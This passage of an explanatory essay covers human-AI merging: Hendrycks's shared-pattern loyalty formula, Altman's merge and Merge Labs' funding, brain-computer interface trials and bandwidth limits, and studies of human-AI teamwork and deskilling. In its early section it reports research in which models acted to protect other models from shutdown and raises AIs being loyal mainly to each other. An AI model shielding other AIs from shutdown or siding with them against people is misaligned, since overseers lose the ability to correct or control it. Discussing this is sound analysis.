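The simplified formula gives Nadia less protection than he suggests. Suppose she and her assistant each have a wellbeing of 10, and nobody else carries any of the assistant's pattern. The assistant's total is 0.95 × 10 for itself plus 0.05 × 10 for her, or 10. If she dies, the assistant becomes the only carrier of their shared memories, and the formula credits them entirely to it. Its total is then 1 × 10, which is still 10, so by this measure it has lost nothing.

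The assistant would lose something if Nadia had been better off than the assistant, if her death made it worse off, or if part of its pattern existed only in her, such as a sense of taste that it relied on but had never recorded. Hendrycks does stress shared history that exists nowhere else, but an assistant that learned enough about her could again do without her. He says that better formulas may exist, so the fault may be in the mathematics and not in the basic idea.

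Strong bonds also lead people to take sides. Hendrycks defends a parent who saves their own child from a fire instead of two strangers, and an AI that cared in this way would also have reason to favour its own person. Two generals could still go to war even if each had a devoted AI assistant. Hendrycks predicts that highly capable AIs will come to care more about those they are close to, and cites research in which models acted to protect other models from being shut down. If AIs are loyal mainly to other AIs, their loyalty could make a conflict with humans worse.

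### Extinction and exclusion

Truthdig argues that Altman's best case amounts to human extinction. A superintelligent AI cannot become a biological human, so the two can form one species only if humans become digital. As evidence, Truthdig notes that in 2016 Altman called uploading the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge and said he would love it. Two years later he signed up with Nectome, a start-up that was to digitise his brain when he died.

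This is a serious objection to uploading everyone, though Altman also allows for milder kinds of merging. Someone with electrodes in their brain is as human as someone with a pacemaker. But a milder merge does less to turn two species into one, so Altman can't easily keep people biological and also rely on the claim that separate species will fight.

Truthdig also expects the billionaires who control AI to keep most people out, and says that Altman expects those who do not merge to be enslaved. The second claim goes beyond the quotation, in which Altman was describing a future with no merge at all. Ball does consider people who decline to merge, and wants them to be free to do so. He doubts that markets alone would let them, and thinks governments would have to protect them. On access, Altman's defenders can say that electronic devices often become cheaper and that companies want customers.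 Buterin's open designs would give people some protection if companies later restricted access.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) suggests that merging could reduce the number of persons, perhaps to one, rather than produce a world of ever more people and machines. In Greg Egan's short story "Closer", for example, two lovers swap bodies, map their brains onto each other and finally become a single digital being. The essay relies mostly on fiction, with a few analogies from physics and biology, so it gives little reason to expect this outcome. Altman can also reply that he wants a team, which has several members. But those members can still disagree, and a merger that made disagreement impossible might leave only one person.

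### The money behind the merge

In January 2026 Altman and his co-founders launched Merge Labs, which is developing brain-computer interfaces. It had $252 million in early-stage seed funding from backers including OpenAI, the investment firm Bain Capital and the video game developer Gabe Newell, according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026). Press reports valued it at about $850 million, according to TechInformed. By comparison, Neuralink was valued at $9 billion after raising $650 million in 2025, and Subsense has raised $27 million.

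OpenAI did not disclose how much it invested in Merge Labs. Bowden (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI*, cites a report that OpenAI made the largest investment, and calls the arrangement circular. Altman runs OpenAI and sits on the board of Merge Labs, which he co-founded "in a personal capacity", according to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026).

OpenAI does not mention a fight between species in its announcement. It says that interfaces will give people a more direct way to express what they want and "a natural, human-centered way for anyone to seamlessly interact with AI". It describes Merge Labs' mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence "to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". These aims are closer to Licklider's partnership than to Altman's essay, though a company seeking customers would have little reason to advertise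 the risk of conflict. OpenAI also expects AI to interpret users' intentions from limited and noisy signals, so it would sometimes have to guess what a person meant before acting.

Merge Labs says it is thinking "in decades rather than years" and hopes to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of implants in brain tissue. In 2017 Altman guessed that the merge would come sooner than most people thought. If the company's timescale is right, its devices may come too late to prevent the conflict he feared, unless superhuman AI is also decades away.

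## How closely a brain can be joined to a machine

Noland Arbaugh lost the use of his body below the neck in an accident at a lake in 2016. In January 2024 he became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. He loved the idea of becoming a cyborg, and he badly wanted to play video games again. According to Ashlee Vance's profile of him in *Life* magazine, a surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed very fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. A device about the size of a quarter now sends signals from the threads wirelessly to a computer.

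### From firing neurons to a moving cursor

A neuron fires by producing a brief electrical pulse, which an electrode can detect if it is close enough. Arbaugh can no longer move his hand, but neurons in his motor cortex still fire when he tries to, and many of them fire faster for some directions of movement than for others.

Suppose a neuron fires 20 pulses a second at rest, 35 when a person tries to move their hand right, and 5 when they try to move it left. A program could move a cursor right by one centimetre a second for every three pulses above 20, and left at the same rate for every three below. At 35 pulses, the cursor would move right at five centimetres a second. Real neurons are much less consistent, and the same attempt might produce 29 pulses one time and 41 the next. The decoder, the program that turns firing into commands, therefore combines signals from many neurons and gives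 each its own weight, so that the random errors partly cancel.

The weights come from training, in which the user typically watches a cursor travel to a series of targets and tries to move a hand along with it. The computer records the firing and adjusts the weights until the decoder's output matches the cursor's direction. The user then takes control of the cursor and learns to correct for its errors, aiming a little further right if it drifts left. When engineers refit the decoder to the new signals, they are fitting it to someone who has already adapted to the old one. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which collects the company's announcements, reports that participants start by trying to move a hand and stop thinking about the hand after a few minutes.

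Speech decoding works similarly. The electrodes sit in areas that control the lips, tongue and voice box, and the person tries to speak. The decoder estimates which speech sound best matches the brain activity at each moment, and a language model picks the most likely words. If the sounds fit both "bear" and "pear", the model will pick "pear" after "she peeled a".

The decoder in these systems picks up attempted movement, which is much narrower than thought. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that a word can be active in the brain while the speaker is considering it among several others, reading it silently or deliberately holding it back. She still has to choose which word to send. An interface that read more of the brain would also pick up more words she had not chosen, and somebody would have to sort them.

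### Sending signals in

Doctors already stimulate the brain electrically to treat Parkinson's disease and some kinds of epilepsy, but this changes how a region behaves and does not deliver a message. Stimulation can also produce simple sensations. Jiang notes that people control a robotic arm better when electrodes in the brain give them a sense of touch from it.

Restoring vision is much harder. In September 2026, Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page listed two active trials, one for controlling devices and one for speech, both of which read from the brain. It listed a trial to restore sight as "upcoming". A domestic cat called Kaya was the first blind patient to receive the company's visual implant.

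In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) took a bleak view of earlier attempts to restore sight by stimulating the retina, because every patient was still legally blind. Results have improved since then. In 2025, Frank Holz and colleagues reported that 26 of 32 people with a form of macular degeneration could see meaningfully better a year after surgeons put a chip under the retina. But the chip replaces lost light-sensing cells while the rest of the visual system works as usual, which is far from putting a thought into someone's head.

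Reading brain activity tolerates more error than writing it. A decoder can misjudge many neurons and still get the average right, but a stimulator has to produce a pattern that means something to the particular brain receiving it. Jiang gives the example of copying the activity of one pianist's cortex into someone else's. The copied activity would have to suit the second person's hands, muscles, sense of touch and way of correcting mistakes, all of which practice normally brings into line. Stimulation might make practice more efficient. Jiang leaves open whether it could ever deliver facts, which don't depend on a particular person's hands or muscles.

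### Sound, molecules and grown neurons

Wire electrodes have two drawbacks. Every thread displaces some brain tissue, as Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) points out, and the electrodes reach very few neurons. In *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), Aleph, a company developing an alternative, says 1,000 electrodes cover at most 0.001 per cent of the brain.

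Merge Labs plans to use ultrasound instead. High-frequency sound waves bounce off moving red blood cells, so the echoes show where blood is flowing. Active neurons soon receive more blood, so a computer can use the blood flow to infer where neurons have been active. This method can image a large part of the brain at once, showing details as small as a tenth of a millimetre.

Functional ultrasound is also slow, because blood takes time to respond. Zhang (2026), in *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*, reports that the equipment can take an image every 200 to 500 milliseconds, but that the blood response limits the useful resolution to one or two seconds. A person speaking at an ordinary 160 words a minute says three to five words in that time, and the blood response would blur them together. Ultrasound may therefore work well for detecting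 that a person is in pain or wants to stop, but poorly for dictation.

Ultrasound can also write to the brain, to a limited extent, because small changes in pressure make neurons more or less active. Avvenire's *Ecografie e ultrasuoni* (2026) describes an experiment on people with severe opioid addiction in which 20 minutes of stimulation, aimed at a region deep in the brain, reduced their craving for up to 90 days. If larger trials confirm the result, this could be a very good treatment, though the same ability would be slightly alarming in a consumer device. Even at its narrowest, the beam is a few millimetres wide, so it acts on many neurons at once. According to Zhang, systems that both read and write with ultrasound are still at the proof-of-concept stage.

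The molecular part of Merge's plan might help with precision. According to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*, the device would connect with neurons at the molecular level and use ultrasound to carry the information. One known approach, sonogenetics, gives chosen cells a gene for a protein that makes them respond to sound. Ultrasound could then affect those cells and largely spare their neighbours. But people would need gene therapy in the brain, which is hard to call non-invasive even without an implanted wire.

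The skull is another difficulty, since it distorts sound. Avvenire reports that Merge is inclined to put hardware underneath it, and that solid results will realistically take more than a decade. A rival, Bridge Neurotech, which grew out of the same non-profit research group, wants a wearable device. "Nobody really wants a hole in the head," its founder, Will Biederman, says in Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). Aleph says that it has imaged the blood vessels of a living brain in fine detail through an intact skull, but such images do not yet reveal what a person is thinking.

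Neuralink has patented an alternative of its own. The US patent, granted in November 2026, covers neurons grown outside the body and laid on the surface of the brain, where they would grow into it. A camera or electrodes would read the neurons, and light would control them. Inside BCI notes that two of the twelve inventors left to found another company in 2021, so the idea is at least five years old.

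### What the trials have shown

Only about a hundred people worldwide had received an implanted interface in a clinical trial by October 2026, according to Infobae. On 25 November Neuralink announced that it had worked with more than 30 participants, and that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin a "pivotal" trial in people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Companies use pivotal trials to seek approval for sale. The FDA's permission covers only the trial, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). At the end of October no regulator had approved a Neuralink device for general use.

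Researchers often measure how well people control a cursor by asking them to click on the one lit square in a grid. With 900 squares, each correct click carries nearly 10 bits of information, because 900 is slightly less than 2 to the tenth power (1,024). One correct click a second is then close to 10 bits a second. In January 2026 Neuralink said that able-bodied people average 8 to 10 bits a second with a mouse. It also said that several of its participants had reached that range and that one, Nick, had passed 10 in his first week.

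This is remarkable for someone who cannot move a mouse. The figures come from the company, though, and scores from different tests are not comparable. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026) measured only 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second for an ordinary mouse. Brainfingers, which users wear on the head, managed 0.3 to 0.5 in the same test, which gives some idea of how much a person currently gives up by avoiding surgery.

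For text, Zheng and Meister count five characters to a word and one bit to a character, which allows a rough comparison.

| Method | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined handwriting, decoded from the brain | 18 | 1.5 |
| Attempted speech, the more accurate system | 32 | 2.7 |
| Ten imagined fingers, Neuralink's best | 40 | 3.3 |
| Attempted speech, the faster system | 62 | 5.2 |
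| Advanced typist | 120 | 10 |
| Comfortable narration | 160 | 13 |

The two speech systems show why speed alone is misleading. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Francis Willett and colleagues, 2023) reported a speed of 62 words a minute with a vocabulary of 125,000, but about 24 per cent of the words were wrong. That leaves about 47 correct words a minute, and a reader has to guess which ones they are. A year later, *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Nicholas Card and colleagues) reported an error rate of only 2.5 per cent for a man with ALS, who spoke at about 32 words a minute and used the system for more than eight months.

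How long an implant lasts is less certain, and a 25-year-old who merged with a machine would presumably want it to last until she was 80. Some of Arbaugh's threads pulled out of his brain after the operation. Neuralink changed its methods, and says that the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 people and that the device has caused no serious harm. But its oldest implant had not reached three years by the end of 2026. BrainGate, an older programme, has a longer record. Daniel Rubin and colleagues (2023), in *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface System*, counted 14 participants who had kept their implants for an average of 872 days, with no brain infections. A safe implant can still record less each year, and Jiang lists poor long-term stability among the field's main practical problems.

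### The bandwidth dispute

Musk's case for a faster connection assumes that the body is the bottleneck, but Zheng and Meister think the bottleneck is elsewhere. "You just can't communicate through your fingers," they quote him as saying. "It's just too slow." They estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, whatever part of the body produces it. Meister described this to The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, as the number of yes-or-no decisions a person can make in a second. By comparison, a typical American home downloads about 262 million bits a second, according to The New York Times (2024).

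Nadia, the caterer, wants to send her fishmonger this message: "Please cancel the salmon and send forty trout on Friday morning instead." It has twelve words and sixty letters. If all 26 letters were equally likely at each position, each letter would carry about 4.7 bits. But English is predictable, and anyone who has read "Frida" can guess the next letter. This lowers the average to about one bit a letter, so the message carries about 60 bits.

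An expert typist, working at 10 bits a second, would take six seconds to type a 12-word message. Someone typing with their thumbs at 40 words a minute would take 18. A perfect interface that carried a million bits a second could send the finished message in 60 millionths of a second, but the user would still have to decide what to say. If Zheng and Meister are right that people think at about 10 bits a second, deciding takes about six seconds, so the interface would make the thumb typist three times as fast but wouldn't help the expert.

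The best evidence that the hands don't explain these low rates comes from tasks that hardly use them. In blindfolded Rubik's cube solving, competitors study the cube before putting on the blindfold. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. One record-holder memorised it in about 5.5 seconds, or nearly 12 bits a second. People who memorise packs of cards reach about 18 bits a second and those who memorise strings of ones and zeros about 5, all far below a million.

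Zheng and Meister use the term "Musk illusion" for the feeling of having far more to say than the body can express. A person could do any one of about a thousand things in the next second, so it feels as if she could do all of them. They suggest that Musk could use a telephone instead of his implant, because they predict that his brain would communicate with a computer through the implant at about 10 bits a second.

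Their number is a rough estimate. Their table gives 39 bits a second for speech, 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. The figure for speech is three times their figure for narration, largely because the two calculations make different allowances for how predictable language is. If the true limit is 50 bits a second, a perfect interface could send Nadia's message in a little over a second, and even the expert typist would become five times as fast. That would be well worth having, but it would not let anyone keep up with a machine that handles millions of bits a second.

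Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the limit leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the nervous system. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports the objection and applies the limit only to language, reading and deliberate choice. That restriction seems fair. A waiter crossing a wet floor with a full tray makes many small corrections without consciously deciding to. An interface that used those signals might control a robot's body very well, but it would not help him tell an AI what he wanted, which is the benefit Musk's argument depends on.

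Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, has a commercial interest in the answer but makes a good technical point. A speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate, even though the number takes up very little data. Likewise, an implant may need thousands of electrodes to recover a decision that contains only a few bits of information. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle adds that people want more from life than decisions. He imagines a carnival game in which the player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right one when it shows a dog. The choice contains one bit. A paralysed player could send that bit and have a robot throw the ball, but would miss the fun of throwing it.

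These are strong reasons to build better implants for people who cannot move or see, but they give little support to Musk's claim. Angle more or less concedes this when he writes that, judged purely by tasks, the data rates of current implants are already "sufficient for us to abandon our bodies".

Every measurement so far has used a natural body, so the brain could contain a faster stream of plans or meanings that no one has been able to tap. Jiang raises this possibility, the most favourable to Musk, and nobody can rule it out yet. But Jiang doubts it, partly because the brain's main rhythms run at similar speeds in mammals whose brains differ in size by a factor of thousands. One explanation is that the brain has always had to keep time with muscles. If so, it would still run at the speed of a hand even if a machine bypassed the hand.

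### Bostrom's objection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already made a more practical case against implants in *Superintelligence* (2014). Brain surgery can cause bleeding and infection, and electrodes can shift. A paralysed person may reasonably accept these risks, but a healthy person can get most of the same benefits from a screen, keyboard and microphone, and can replace them when better ones come out.

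Bostrom points out that the eyes already send the brain about ten million bits a second, and that the brain has a great deal of machinery for interpreting them. Reading is slow because understanding takes time. He also doubts that people could simply download ideas, because each brain stores what it knows in its own way.

A defender of implants can reply that brains adapt. A baby learns to make sense of signals from her eyes, so an adult might gradually learn to use a new stream of signals from a computer. Bostrom answers that if the brain can learn to find patterns in a new stream, engineers might as well show the patterns to the eyes or play them to the ears. I find this hard to rebut for anything that can be seen or heard.

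His argument is weaker as a case against all interfaces. It depends on the benefit being small compared with the burden of surgery, and a comfortable headset would remove most of that burden. People buy wireless headphones to avoid the trouble of a cable. If a wearable device let Nadia send her order silently while carrying a tray, she might well want one. But this convenience would not protect humanity from a stronger species.

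### Could it come in time?

Neuralink implanted three people in 2024 and had 21 participants by the end of January 2026. By late November it had just over 30, about ten more than in January, though this count does not show how many devices it made. On the last day of 2025, Musk wrote that the company would start "high-volume production" in 2026 and almost entirely automate the operation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*. UNIAN reports that the company also expects healthy people to begin receiving implants by 2030.

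If the number of Neuralink users doubled every year from 30, it would pass a million in about 15 years, around 2041. A tenfold increase every year would reach a million in under five years, but would require finding enough surgeons or finishing the robots to do the operations. A million people is roughly one in eight thousand of the world's population, and a merger meant to prevent a conflict between species would need far more.

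AI is advancing much faster than implants. When Arbaugh had his operation, most people knew AI as a chatbot that answered one question at a time. Two years later, by the figures Salib and Goldstein cite, agents could do work that would take a person hours. A company can also move all its users to a new model in an afternoon, whereas each implant needs an operation and then years of follow-up. Zheng and Meister assume that machines' computing power doubles every two years. If implants took 15 years to reach a million users, computing power would grow about 180-fold in that time, while the people with implants would still make decisions at the same speed as before.

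AI might help interfaces catch up. OpenAI expects it to speed up neuroscience, bioengineering and device design, and plans to work with Merge Labs on AI models for science. This could well shorten laboratory research, but finding out whether an implant still works after ten years will take ten years unless regulators accept some substitute.

A convincing result would have to come from healthy people. Researchers could give volunteers the same AI and the same difficult work, such as designing a bridge or finding a fault in a large program. Half would use a brain interface, and half would use a good screen, a keyboard and a microphone. Advocates of merging need the first group to do much better, and its lead to grow as the interfaces and the AI improve. A simpler sign would be a healthy user deliberately sending 50 bits a second, month after month, on a test where a mouse gives 10. If scores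 stayed near 10 as companies added electrodes, that would suggest Zheng and Meister were right about where the limit lies. The present trials cannot settle this because they enrol people with paralysis, such as Arbaugh, who used a stick held in his mouth before his implant.

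## What working with AI does to performance and skill

People can work with AI through an ordinary screen, without an implant, and researchers have run hundreds of experiments on how well they do it. Complementarity means that a human and an AI together do better than either does alone. This is a demanding standard, because the pair has to beat its better member. A person with a calculator does sums far better than a person without one, but usually no better than the calculator alone.

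### Counting the corrections

Suppose Nadia, the caterer, asks her assistant to mark 100 dishes as safe or unsafe for a guest with a nut allergy. She then goes through the list and changes whatever looks wrong to her. The accuracy of the final list is

*T* = *A* + *C* − *S*

Here *A* is the share of dishes the AI gets right by itself, *C* is the share where she corrects a wrong answer, and *S* is the share where she replaces a right answer with a wrong one. If the AI gets 90 of 100 dishes right, and she corrects 4 of its 10 errors but changes 6 of its right answers to wrong ones, her hour of work leaves the list with 90 + 4 − 6 = 88 right answers, two fewer than the AI got alone.

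A more accurate AI makes it harder for her to improve on its answers. If it gets 98 of 100 dishes right, she can correct at most 2 answers and could spoil 98. To break even, she has to be 49 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one, compared with nine times if the AI is 90 per cent accurate.

The formula counts all errors equally, but some matter more to a caterer than others. If the 4 errors she corrected were dishes with nuts in them, and the 6 correct answers she changed were safe dishes she took off the menu, she may have saved the guest's life. A team can therefore score worse than the AI and still be the better choice.

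### Chess teams and their engines

Chess is the standard example of successful human–machine teamwork. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later, in León, Spain, he drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match where both players could consult a computer. Later "freestyle" tournaments let anyone enter with any help they liked.

Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the 2005 freestyle chess tournament. They were rated 1685 and 1398, and some of the grandmasters in the tournament were about 1,000 points stronger, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Without computers, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent would expect to score about one point in 300 games. The amateurs ran four chess programs on three computers, and in the final they beat a team that included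 a grandmaster and also had computers.

The engines of the time calculated short sequences of moves extremely well but were weaker at long plans, so a person could supply the plan and use the engine to check it for blunders. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, reports Kasparov's view that the amateurs' skill in managing several engines could make up for their weakness at chess.

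Human–computer teams did outperform engines, but by less than the story suggests. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 and about the same number by computers alone. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'.

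Engines then improved, as Jon Edwards describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023). Edwards won the 32nd world championship in correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use engines. In 2017 he beat the Russian champion with a move that engines missed because it seemed at first to lose a piece. Engines based on neural networks missed far fewer such moves. An earlier world champion, Hans Berliner, had finished with twelve more wins than losses. Edwards won his title with two more, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. Strong events now often end with every game drawn.

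In one game from that final, he spent 37 moves manoeuvring his opponent into advancing a pawn. He believed he could force the next advance too, using a plan the engines could not find, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a player to claim a draw after that many.

Draws alone don't prove that people add nothing, since two excellent teams may draw because neither makes a mistake. A 2017 freestyle tournament gives a more direct comparison, though it is only one event. An engine playing alone came first, and the best human–engine team came third. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* explains the decline much as the formula does: a person working with an engine that plays better than they do has fewer chances to improve its moves but can still make them worse.

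A weaker partner might still fill gaps in a stronger one's play. Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, paired a chess program that imitates human players with a self-taught superhuman one. The study found high potential for synergy, but such a team benefits only if something reliably chooses the weaker player's move when that move is better. A person who cannot see why the engine chose its move will find that hard.

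### From a hundred experiments to four hundred papers

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled studies of many kinds of work, from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews. They started with 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had to measure the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments produced 370 results on different scales, which the researchers converted into a common unit, Hedges' *g*. A *g* of 1 means roughly that one group's average is one standard deviation above the other's.

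On average, humans working with AI did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). A company that only compares its staff's performance before and after they get an AI will see the gain, but not whether the AI would have done better alone.

The average combines tasks with very different results. When people chose among fixed options, teams did worse than the better partner alone (−0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, teams did better (0.19), but with only 34 results this gain could easily have been due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often combines an idea, which the person can supply, with routine details, which the AI can fill in.

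Which partner was better alone mattered even more. Teams did better than either partner alone when the human was stronger (0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54). In one of the studies discussed, people did several tasks alone and with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. They identified 81 per cent of birds correctly alone and 90 per cent with the AI. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone.

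In the bird task, the AI alone was wrong on 27 of every 100 birds. People working with it got 17 more right than it did alone, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, the people who most need an AI's help are also the worst at judging its advice.

In more than 95 per cent of these systems, the AI gave its answer and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. The evidence therefore mostly covers people checking a finished answer, which is only one, perhaps poor, way of working with AI.

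The AI in those experiments was mostly an older kind that sorts or predicts. The same researchers have now repeated their analysis for generative AI, which writes text and makes images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report 1,955 results from 420 papers as of 26 October 2026. The pattern is almost the same. People did better with AI than without it (0.53), but in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). The earlier success in creative tasks had given some reason to hope that generative AI would do better.

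Teams that divided the work did better in the new data. Explanations from the AI were also associated with larger gains over unaided people, whereas in 2024 they had made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as leads for further experiments, since the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction for the update. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI from another company checked 30 more. The second AI agreed with 90 per cent of the first screening decisions and found no wrong figures in the extracted data. These results are encouraging, but the samples are small, and two AIs can make the same mistake. The update also leaves out papers that have not been peer reviewed. Peer review takes time, so many of the experiments it includes probably used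 models that newer ones have since surpassed.

### Doctors who saw the answer second

The clinical evidence is detailed enough to apply the formula directly. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reanalysed seven sets of medical judgements in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, then gave a final answer. The figures below are calculated from their counts as percentages of all judgements, so each row adds up apart from rounding.

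| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Corrected | Spoiled | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76.3 | 80.2 | +13.1 | −16.1 | 77.3 |
| Heart traces | 59.3 | 70.0 | +8.6 | −12.1 | 66.4 |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 73.0 | 83.5 | +8.0 | −13.6 | 77.9 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 77.7 | 80.8 | +7.6 | −8.0 | 80.3 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 82.6 | 80.0 | +12.6 | −8.3 | 84.2 |
| Spine X-rays | 78.8 | 77.8 | +19.1 | −8.7 | 88.2 |
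| Bowel lesions | 76.9 | 72.9 | +11.3 | −4.0 | 80.2 |

The doctors improved with AI in all seven, but the team did better than either the doctors or the AI alone only in the last three, where the doctors had been at least slightly better than the AI. This agrees with the 2024 meta-analysis. Five of the seven used a simulated AI. The two that used a real one, for spine X-rays and bowel lesions, both succeeded, but two are too few to show that real systems work better with doctors than simulated ones.

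In all four failures, the doctors would have scored higher if they had accepted the AI's answers more often. In the bleeding study, they kept a wrong answer 649 times after seeing the AI's right one, and gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one only 75 times. The other three failures have the same pattern. Campagner and colleagues, who reported these counts, instead blame a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Blind trust in machines does not explain these results, though warnings about it may be sensible elsewhere.

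In the same study, the doctors also held on to 410 right answers when the AI was wrong, so they were not simply stubborn. Campagner and colleagues prove that if the final answer is always the shared one when doctor and AI agree, the team beats both partners exactly when two conditions hold. In disagreements where the doctor prevails, the AI must be wrong more often than right, and in those where the AI prevails, the doctor must be wrong more often than right. Meeting these conditions depends on whether the doctor can tell when to overrule the AI and when to defer to it, which neither partner's overall accuracy can establish.

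### Skill when the machine is off

In all these experiments, people brought skills they had mostly learned without AI. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied what happens to such skills among 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The AI marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. Doctors still did some examinations without it after it was introduced, and the researchers compared these with examinations from the three months before.

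The study measured how often expert doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Before the AI was introduced, they found one in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. Within a few months of its introduction, the rate when they worked without it had fallen by about a fifth, to 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations.

The study can't establish that AI caused the fall, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The patients before and after were different people, and the researchers could adjust for only some of the differences between them. The centres also did far more examinations in the second period, 1,382 including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Three months is too short to show whether the loss would last. Still, missing adenomas is serious enough that hospitals should check for the same fall.

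Experiments with learners give stronger evidence about cause. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) followed nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey as they practised mathematics. One group had only books and notes, another had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and a third had a tutor version of the chatbot that held back answers and gave hints written with teachers' help. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48 per cent and the tutor by 127 per cent. All the students then took an exam without AI. The ordinary chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than the book group, while the tutor group scored about the same as the book group.

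Adults can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a later quiz about the library, compared with 67 per cent for those without, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Some users of the assistant did well on the quiz, mostly those who asked it for explanations as well as code. This fits Adhikari's simple model, in which knowledge grows when people combine ideas and recall them for themselves, and shrinks when they leave that work to AI. Adhikari has not fitted the model to any data.

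Other studies have found that AI improves skill. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin and colleagues gave 194 Harvard physics students one lesson from a carefully designed AI tutor and another in a well-taught class. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time. The researchers tested them straight after each lesson, so they did not measure how much the students remembered a year later.

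In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support workers whose software suggested replies. With the suggestions, workers resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained most. When the software broke down, workers who had used it for some time still handled chats faster than before they got it. They seem to have learned from the suggestions, which the researchers say spread the best workers' habits to everyone else.

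People can learn a lot from a machine even when it no longer needs a human partner. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players and found that their play improved after AI began to beat them. Edwards ran his favourite old chess games through new engines and found serious errors in almost all of them. Chess and Go players have a stronger reason to learn from the machine than a programmer whose assistant is always available, because they must play most games without it.

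### Hybrid intelligence, or oil and water

Zeynep Akata and colleagues (2020), in *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence*, propose building systems that strengthen human intellect instead of replacing it, so that people and machines together can reach goals that neither could reach alone. They call for AI that can work with people, adapt to them, behave responsibly and explain itself. Such an AI might learn that one doctor often misses a certain sort of fracture and ask her to look again when it detects one.

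Chirag Shah, who teaches information science at the University of Washington, thinks such programmes force together things that do not mix. He gives three reasons in *Oil and Water* (2025). People seek information because they are uncertain, while an AI processes patterns and has no uncertainty to resolve. People develop their understanding over time, while an AI delivers a finished result at once. People also have a stake in the answer, which the machine does not. He would design AI as infrastructure, with clear marks separating the machine's pattern-matching from the person's own thinking.

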